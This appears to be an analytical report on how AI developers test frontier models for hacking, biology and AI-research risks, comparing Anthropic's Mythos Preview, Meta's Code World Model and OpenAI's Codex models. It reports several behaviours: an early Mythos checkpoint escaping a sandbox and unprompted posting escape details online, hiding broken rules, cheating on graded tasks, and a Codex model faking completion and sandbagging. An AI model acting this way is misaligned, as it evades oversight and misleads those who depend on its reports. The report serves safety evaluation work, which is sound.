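In a second test, Carlini and colleagues ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in at most 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once, but never tier 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs.

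Scores on older benchmarks were already too high to show such a change. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials, so the company no longer considers that benchmark informative. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the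 first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and poorly defended systems. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two equally able checkpoints could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts, but the first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a model's capabilities can change in later versions without a new release.

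In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also used a revised CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on that benchmark from 16 points to 9.

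Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily inspected code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the big change was in exploit development, so that is the jump an account of the model's training has to explain.

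### Biology and AI research

Anthropic tested the model in other hazard domains too. The table gives the results that allow a direct comparison with Opus 4.6.

| Domain | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Two long virology tasks (scores out of 1) | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images (score out of 1) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Critical errors in protocols written with the model's help (out of 18; lower is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |
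| AI research | Making the training of a language model faster | 34× | 52× |
| AI research | Making a demanding computing routine faster | 190× | 399× |
| AI research | Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% |
| AI research | Rediscovering the key insights of an unpublished project | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Mythos Preview's biggest gain in biology was in the protocol trial, where biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. The group using it averaged 2.3 fewer critical errors than the group using Opus 4.6, but was still far from the average of below 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. The trial was also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although it could spread its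 16 hours over four days instead of three. Since an older model can beat a newer one by one error in this trial, a lead of 2.3 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview helps more.

Other biological tests showed little change. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and no one gave it a 4. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found the results no better than those from earlier models. The model did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening.

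The experts praised the model for drawing together published research across fields, but criticised it for overcomplicated plans, misplaced confidence and a failure to challenge bad assumptions. If better software debugging carried over smoothly to laboratory work, the model should have improved most at seeing why a plan would fail, but that was still its main weakness.

Scores rose on every AI research task in the table, but the tests had become too easy to show whether the model was dangerous. Differences in setup mattered as much as differences between models. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 had made the computing routine 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard software. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat, including training a forecasting model on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded the affected runs.

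Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its experience of using the model. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of research, partly because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model remained below its threshold for automated AI research.

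Hacking and AI research thus improved together, as one would expect if both depend on programming and working through long tasks. Biology improved less, but the tests have no common scale, so a gain of nine points on a set of questions can't be compared directly with a rise from no hijacked programs to ten.

### Reckless behaviour in early checkpoints

The training also produced problems in how the model tended to behave, which Anthropic discovered only after its staff had begun using the model. Anthropic gave staff wide access to an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had escaped on obscure public websites. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke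 a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version.

Anthropic had run automated tests of the model's behaviour throughout training, but these could not simulate long working sessions on networked computers, where most of the trouble occurred. Staff had also seen the model exploit weak checks during training but could not tell what that would mean in real use. The model behaved most recklessly before release, so a developer that waited until release to test for loss of control would have missed that period.

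### Where the hacking skill may have come from

Anthropic said it did not deliberately teach the model to write exploits, but the training could still have included security tasks. A large collection of programming tasks could easily include repairing vulnerabilities, or even solving hacking puzzles, without anyone intending to teach the model to attack systems. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

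The difference matters because Anthropic had already trained one model for security. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a small team worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. With one attempt per Cybench challenge, Sonnet 4.5 then did better than Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, did with ten. Some of that gain may have come from other improvements, but Anthropic attributes it to the security work. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it used the same tasks to train Mythos Preview.

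This suggests that Mythos Preview may have practised finding and repairing flaws, and that the ability to exploit them may have followed. That explanation is consistent with everything Anthropic has published. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. If so, the skill spread beyond what Anthropic meant to teach, but only from one part of security to another, which would tell us little about a training run made up of ordinary programming tasks.

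A more sceptical explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on attacks directly. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because success is hard to achieve but easy for a program to check, and developers have plenty of open-source software to train models on. A developer that already trains models on coding tasks has most of the necessary tools. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, and the evidence for it is only circumstantial.

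The main circumstantial evidence for targeted training is that exploit development improved much more than other skills, which is typical when training is aimed at one skill. But tests that count only complete successes exaggerate such differences. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose by about 38%, while the number of complete attacks rose from none to three.

A rough calculation shows how much of the Firefox result this could explain. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps, that every step must succeed, and that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 300 attempts. Its success rate per step would be

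(2/300)^(1/10) ≈ 0.61

For Mythos Preview, with 181 successes in 250 trials, it would be

(181/250)^(1/10) ≈ 0.97

The failure rate per step would have fallen from 39% to 3%. Compounding makes the improvement look more dramatic, but a twelvefold drop in failures is still very large. Real exploits do not consist of ten equally hard steps, and the jump might instead have come from one crucial step that Opus 4.6 almost never managed. Since most of the successes used the same two bugs, learning to handle those two would have been enough to produce most of the increase in the score.

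The model's general abilities are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index, which rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before that period, depending on where the break is placed. So the model was unusually capable in general, not only at hacking. AISI also found that, before Mythos Preview, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. For software engineering, figures from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. If the same improvements drive both skills, the rates should be similar, but they could also be similar because developers were training for both.

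General improvement probably accounts for much of the jump in hacking skill, since the model improved at so many things at once. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much security training added.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic says the training data included public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". This is consistent with every explanation above. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many of the reinforcement-learning tasks rewarded the model for finding, repairing or exploiting a vulnerability. Counting only the tasks labelled "security" would miss some of these, because many ordinary bug reports concern flaws that an attacker could use.

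Scores from successive checkpoints would help more. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model during training, so it may already have some of these scores. If the model's exploit score rose during training on ordinary programming, before any security tasks, that would be strong evidence for transfer. If the score stayed flat until the security tasks began, direct training would be the better explanation.

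The most convincing test would be to train two copies of one checkpoint, one on the full set of tasks and the other on the same set with the security tasks replaced by ordinary ones. Repeating a frontier run would be very expensive, but a short run from a late checkpoint might be enough. Anthropic wouldn't need to publish the training data. It gave outside reviewers confidential details about the research behind the model's general gains, and it could do the same here.

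### What the case implies for a math or code run

Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, the case does not show that a coding run alone can produce such a jump. Mythos Preview was a new model rather than Opus 4.6 with further training. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but it has not described those advances. Coding, reasoning and autonomy all improved together, so no one can tell how much each contributed. Further training on only math or code starts from a finished model and changes it far less.

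AISI's comparison of two checkpoints is closer to that situation, because both came from the same model. But Anthropic has not said how it trained the model between them. The controlled experiments on smaller models are still better evidence of what math or code training does by itself. Mythos Preview shows how much could be at stake if the effect is larger in a frontier model.

This evidence is enough to justify testing for hacking during a substantial coding run as well as at the end. The tests should measure exploit development separately from the discovery of flaws, since a developer that tracked only discovery might have seen little change in Mythos Preview. AI research is the next capability to test. The gains in biology were too small to justify an in-depth evaluation after every coding run, but a screening evaluation would show whether a particular run had produced larger ones.

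The hacking tests also have to be hard enough to show a gain, and they are quickly becoming obsolete. After Mythos Preview, AISI built a series of harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

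Harder tests still exist. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of outside tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

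## Meta's choice of test domains for Code World Model

Meta's Code World Model is far weaker than Mythos Preview, but Meta published much more about its training. It has 32 billion parameters, and Meta designed it to write code and reason about what code does when it runs. Meta released the weights for noncommercial research in September 2025, after testing the model on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and honesty.

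Meta first published the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* on 24 September 2025. A later copy is dated 11 May 2026, but the rival models it covers are all from 2025, so its scores reflect the open models of that year.

### How Meta trained the model

According to *CWM* (2025), a technical paper by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, the model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. It then trained on another 5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them code or closely related material. These included records of Python programs running line by line and of an AI agent fixing faulty software. After supervised fine-tuning, Meta trained the model with reinforcement learning, at first on a mix of 40% software engineering tasks, 40% competitive programming and 20% math.

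That last stage trained the model almost entirely on benign domains. Automatic checks graded every task, and Meta left out training on human preferences because it did not intend to build a chatbot. A third of the training data repeated material from the fine-tuning stage, which probably helped the model keep its other skills.

### What Meta tested and what it left out

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published that February, covered dangerous capabilities in only two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. To be included, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible with existing tools and resources), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta argued that these criteria would focus its efforts on the most urgent risks rather than theoretical ones.

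The framework did not prescribe a fixed set of tests. A model good enough at coding would typically be tested for hacking, so Code World Model was an obvious candidate. The framework was meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, arguably did not. Meta assessed it anyway, citing its competitive performance.

The most important omission for a coding model is AI research. The framework mentioned automated AI research only as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* doesn't test for it or explain why. Meta also left out parts of the domains it did test. The framework listed large-scale fraud as a catastrophic cyber outcome, but the tests covered only breaking into corporate networks and exploiting previously unknown flaws. The biology tests focused on known agents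 rather than new ones.

Meta also did not try to make the model more dangerous through further training, as an attacker might. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor assumption when the weights are public, because one expert can remove the safety training, or train the model to hack, and then publish the result for others to use. Meta's report cites Volkov (2024), which describes removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes. OpenAI had already tried to make gpt-oss-120b more dangerous through further training before Meta used it as a comparison model. Meta said it intended to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

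### Hacking results

Meta compared Code World Model with three other open-weight models: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and gpt-oss-120b. In the practical hacking tests, each model could run system commands and Python programs. It had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
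|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-cyber, multiple-choice questions | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Native-code exploits, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta tested the models on machines from Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into computers. Meta told the models which kinds of flaws each machine had, and when a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and it moved on to the next step. Even with this help, no model completed a full attack. In the native-code challenges, the models had to exploit a flaw in a compiled program, usually to run their own code on a remote system, and they solved only easy ones.

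Meta concluded that Code World Model was comparable to or below the other models. It never had the sole highest score, but it scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-cyber and higher than Llama 4 Maverick on Cybench. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so differences of one to three challenges could easily be due to chance.

Meta's choice of tools may also have put Code World Model at a disadvantage. *CWM* reports that the model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with the tools it had trained on, but only 37.6% with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler setup. Meta based its hacking setup on Mini-SWE-Agent. Every model had the same tools, but Code World Model may have lost more than its rivals because it had trained with different ones. It would have ranked first if it had solved two more Cybench challenges.

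Counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, but it hides gains in reliability, which seem to be the main effect of math and code training. If training raised a model's success rate on a challenge from 30% to 90%, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise only from 97% to almost 100%. Meta should also have reported the success rate for a single attempt.

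### Chemistry, biology and honesty

The chemical and biological tests covered knowledge and the ability to find faults in experiments. Meta gave scores for human experts on three of the tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | – |
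| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in lab protocols | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | – |
| Meta's knowledge test, one correct answer | 69.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 76.5 | – |
| Meta's knowledge test, several correct answers | 28.7 | 40.7 | 35.2 | 42.2 | – |
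| Meta's protocol test | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | – |

Code World Model's ranking is weak evidence about the effect of its training. It came last on every test except BioLP-Bench, where it beat two of the other models. The BioLP-Bench result is consistent with coding practice helping a model find faults but not recall facts, but the model also came last on Meta's protocol test, which asks models to spot missing steps and correct the order of a procedure. Its size may also explain its low scores, since it is much smaller than the other models, and smaller models usually store fewer facts.

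The weakest of the four models scored within two points of experts on the three tests with an expert baseline. It answered these questions about as well as specialists, which is a reason to investigate further, though it doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through a real experiment. Comparing the model only with other models would not have revealed this concern.

To test the model's propensities, Meta used MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its own knowledge. Code World Model was honest in 44.8% of the cases where graders could establish its knowledge, compared with 49.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, 48.4% for Qwen3-Coder and 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. These figures count refusals as honest. When graders could also see Code World Model's written reasoning, its score rose to 55.5%, because the reasoning often revealed its knowledge. Telling the model to reason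 openly about conflicts between its knowledge and its instructions raised the score for final answers to 56.8%.

Meta also tested whether the model resisted correction or sought power. Meta said it found nothing concerning but did not publish the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret.

### The argument from models already public

Meta based its decision to release the weights mainly on a comparison with the other three models, which attackers can already download. Another model that is no better at helping attackers should add little risk. This is a reasonable argument for a model that is behind its rivals, but it shows only that releasing the model makes little difference, not that the model is safe.

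The argument takes little work to make because nobody has to decide which score would be dangerous. Meta could run automated tests on four models and compare the results, without recruiting novices for laboratory trials or building a realistic company network. Some faults in the tests also matter less in a comparison. For example, if a 15-minute limit lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the models' ranking stays the same.

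The hacking results also support the release without a comparison to other models, since a model that can't finish an attack on any of ten practice machines, even with hints, is unlikely to break into a well-defended company by itself. The biology results aren't reassuring on their own, so the case for release depends much more on the comparison in that domain.

The argument becomes dangerous when every developer uses it. Suppose the best public model solves 25% of a hacking test, and developers ignore differences of up to five points because the test is too small to measure them. A developer can then release a model that solves 30%, which becomes the baseline for one that solves 35%. After ten such releases, public models solve 75% of the test, although no single release seemed to add risk.

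Meta's 2025 framework had this problem. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Once one company had released a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one from another company could not meet that definition. The second release might add little risk, but by then the first could not be undone, so somebody has to apply an absolute limit to whichever model is most capable.

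When a new model outperforms its rivals, the comparison shows that the old justification no longer applies, but not whether the model is dangerous. If Code World Model had solved 14 Cybench challenges instead of 10, Meta would have needed some other way to decide whether a model that could solve 14 was dangerous.

Two models with equal scores may also differ in who can use them. Code World Model can run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, whereas Qwen3-Coder has fifteen times as many parameters. A small model that matches a large one gives more people the same ability and is cheaper to fine-tune for attacks. But gpt-oss-120b could also run on one such processor, so Code World Model probably increased access only slightly.

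Showing that a model is no worse than others is a poor argument that its dishonesty is acceptable, because a dishonest model misleads its own users even if other models are equally dishonest. The comparison is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker will choose the most useful model available and a weaker one adds little risk.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these scores show how the code training changed the model's capabilities. The model solved 10 Cybench challenges, but it might have solved fewer, more or the same number before that training.

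Meta released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so outside researchers could run much of the missing test themselves by giving both versions the public hacking and biology tests. They would need to prompt each version differently, because the earlier one doesn't write out its reasoning unless the tester turns that on.

Even this comparison would probably underestimate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the "before" checkpoint had already learned from earlier reinforcement learning runs. Meta repeatedly trained an early version of the model with reinforcement learning, collected its successful attempts at software tasks, and used them as examples for fine-tuning. Over several rounds, this raised the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified from almost nothing to 43%, and the final run raised it to 53.9%. Outsiders also cannot measure the effect of the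 5-trillion-token stage, which trained the model on far more code, because Meta did not release a checkpoint from before it.

### Meta's later rules

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework in April 2026, fills several of these gaps. It adds a third domain, loss of control, which includes automated AI research on the grounds that AI development could become faster than Meta's ability to test new models. Meta will test a model further if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, so strong coding skills can now lead to tests for AI research as well as hacking.

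Meta now promises to train models with public weights in the dangerous domains to estimate the upper limit of what they can do. It has also set an absolute threshold for hacking. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, must be tested on more realistic ones. Code World Model scored 25% on Cybench, so it would probably have fallen below that threshold.

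Under the new framework, a model now reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models could do the same. Meta also now judges whether an outcome is new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so each release no longer raises the baseline. But its definition of an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, still allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. Meta's response to the critical threshold is now to continue development with safeguards rather than stop it.

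The rules for repeat testing are less clear. Meta says it typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training. An update to a released model needs a new preparedness report if it uses substantially more computing power relative to the total used for the last reported version, crosses a risk threshold, or materially increases capabilities in a tested domain. A model keeps its old risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning improves those capabilities, and Meta does not define how large a change must be to count as material.

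A short training run on math or code would rarely use enough computing power to require a new report, so whether Meta needed one would depend on how much the model's dangerous capabilities had grown. Meta would have to test the model to find that out. It promises a preliminary assessment before trying a version on a small share of users, if that version is likely to be more capable in a risk area. But someone must judge whether that is likely before testing the model.

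Meta has tested its recent releases more broadly. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the description published with an open-weight model about the size of Code World Model, lists all three domains. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares a new model with its rivals and with its predecessor, Muse Spark. The new model scored 82.5 on MASK, down from Muse Spark's 89.1, a drop that a comparison with rivals alone (44.1, 82.4 and 90.3) would not have shown.

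## How OpenAI tested its Codex models after coding-focused training

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI released three models built for Codex, its programming agent, and published test results for each one in biology, hacking and AI research. OpenAI did not train any of them only on code. But GPT-5.2-Codex is a coding version of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had also tested, so comparing their results comes close to the before-and-after comparison that Meta did not publish for Code World Model.

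### How OpenAI decides whether an update needs testing

The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025 and is now revising, applies to any new or updated model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI already has safeguards for the risks at that level. Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

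| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
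| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

The framework gives examples of what it covers. These include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". That wording is circular because OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model the framework covers, but someone must already have noticed a large gain to know whether an incremental update is covered.

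According to a footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that did not cross a High threshold, the resulting model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. The footnote mentions safety measures, not tests, but it qualifies the sentence about which updates the framework covers, so it probably exempts such models from both.

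It is hard to say what would count as a reason to suspect that a coding run has made a model better at hacking. Coding runs are meant to raise coding scores, so if a higher score is reason enough, every successful run loses its exemption from testing. If it is not, a run could make a model much better at hacking and OpenAI would have no duty to check. OpenAI can avoid both problems only by running at least a few quick hacking tests on every update.

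In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), according to *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version. This trigger was not circular, because a developer can estimate effective compute without testing the model. The second version has no such interval, but one would rarely have helped here, because a short coding run adds far too little computation to double the total.

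When the framework covers a model, the screening results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. If the scores are below levels that OpenAI set in advance, the group can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. Otherwise, it can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or ask for an in-depth evaluation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

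OpenAI tested all three Codex models in every domain in the table, so the loophole did not affect them. It also closed the loophole for hacking, at least for new models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in that domain.

The three models received these ratings:

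| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | High, carried over | Below High, on new results | Below High, on new results |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | High, carried over | Below High, on new results | Below High, on new results |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High, carried over | Treated as High, on new results | Below High, on new results |

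### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the effect of endurance

According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the model on a reasoning model trained on software engineering, math, research, medicine and other areas. OpenAI then trained it on real software tasks, such as code review. It also taught the model to condense its work when it runs out of room for text, a process called compaction, so that it can continue one task across millions of tokens.

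The model has no single parent with a full set of published scores, so the table compares it with whichever earlier model OpenAI reported.

| Domain | Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Lower | 77% (experts: 80%) |
| Biology | Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols, with refusals counted as successes | Lower | 40% |
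| Hacking | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 27% (GPT-5) | 76% |
| Hacking | Four attacks on simulated networks | 1 completed (GPT-5.1) | 4 completed |
| AI research | Reproducing published research | 34% (GPT-5.1) | 40% |
| AI research | Machine-learning competitions | 12% (GPT-5.1) | 17% |
| AI research | Diagnosing 20 past problems at OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5) | 8% |

The capture-the-flag score nearly tripled in three months. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement in hacking to the model's ability to keep working on long tasks. Hacking requires exploring many dead ends and running commands whose long logs quickly fill a model's context window. If OpenAI is right, a skill that helps with large programming jobs also made the model better at hacking, without it having to learn anything new about security.

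Irregular, the outside security firm, found no such jump. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, while GPT-5 had solved 29. That difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't show a large gain. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it. OpenAI, by contrast, let the model continue through as many as ten context windows, the blocks of text it can handle at once.

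Both results could be correct. The model may have been no better than GPT-5 at any single step of an attack but much better at continuing through a long one. If so, OpenAI's figure is the better guide to the risk, because an attacker would use compaction too. Outside testers need enough time and the right tools to bring out any abilities the latest training added, or their results will be falsely reassuring.

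METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. METR assessed two dangers, automated AI research and models that survive and spread outside human control, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" on both. It judged that even a model that could complete 20-hour tasks half the time would not be capable enough to pose these dangers, and it did not expect further development to reach that level within six months.

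If testers find a model far below the danger level, they can also handle small updates by saying how much the model would have to improve before anyone needed to repeat the full assessment. That estimate depends on the trend continuing and on information from the developer. In this case, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before it was published.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max deceived about as often overall as GPT-5, but in some tasks it more often faked completing its work or deliberately underperformed. Apollo thought this might indicate a greater tendency to exploit weak checks. Such a change is a concern after training on automatically graded code, but the model's training was too mixed to show that coding tasks caused it.

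### GPT-5.2-Codex and its parent

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for agentic coding, with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". OpenAI did not disclose whether the extra training included security tasks. The table combines the addendum's results with outside results published two months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

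| Domain | Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | Similar | Similar |
| Hacking | OpenAI's simulated networks | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Hacking | Irregular, network attacks | 100% | 68% |
| Hacking | Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% |
| Hacking | Irregular, avoiding detection | 53% | 52% |
| AI research | Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | Same | Same |
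| AI research | Reproducing published research | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage | Apollo's tests (maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.66 |

These results give little evidence that coding-focused training made GPT-5.2 a much better hacker. In OpenAI's own comparison on simulated networks, the Codex version completed one more scenario than GPT-5.2. That scenario was Leaked Token, which it completed through a weakness that OpenAI had left in by accident. On Irregular's tests, the Codex version did no better than GPT-5.2 in any category and much worse in one. It may still be "significantly stronger" than older models.

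OpenAI's scoring rule makes differences of one scenario almost meaningless. It gives a model 16 attempts at each scenario and records a pass if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at some scenario. Its chance of a pass is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

Two copies of the same model would then get different results on that scenario about half the time. Chance may be one reason that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the older model, passed 9 of the 11 scenarios, including two that both GPT-5.2 models failed.

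Irregular's scores also vary for the same model. In December, it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex solved 79% of network attack challenges, but in its later run, with different software around the model, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 68%. The model had trained to work with OpenAI's coding tools, so other tools may have put it at a disadvantage, as may have happened to Code World Model. That could explain part of GPT-5.2-Codex's 32-point deficit on network attacks, but probably not all.

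On the test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined or deflected 30% of the questions, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex, which was trained from it, did so for 0.1%. OpenAI says the refusals explain the parent model's lower score. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that training on code had taught the model biology.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, to avoid underestimating the model. If a model refuses 30% of questions and gets three-quarters of the others right, this rule raises its score from 52.5% to 82.5%. The method is cautious but not very informative, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question on a long-form test about biological weapons. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version with almost no refusals, and publishing those results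 would have been much more informative.

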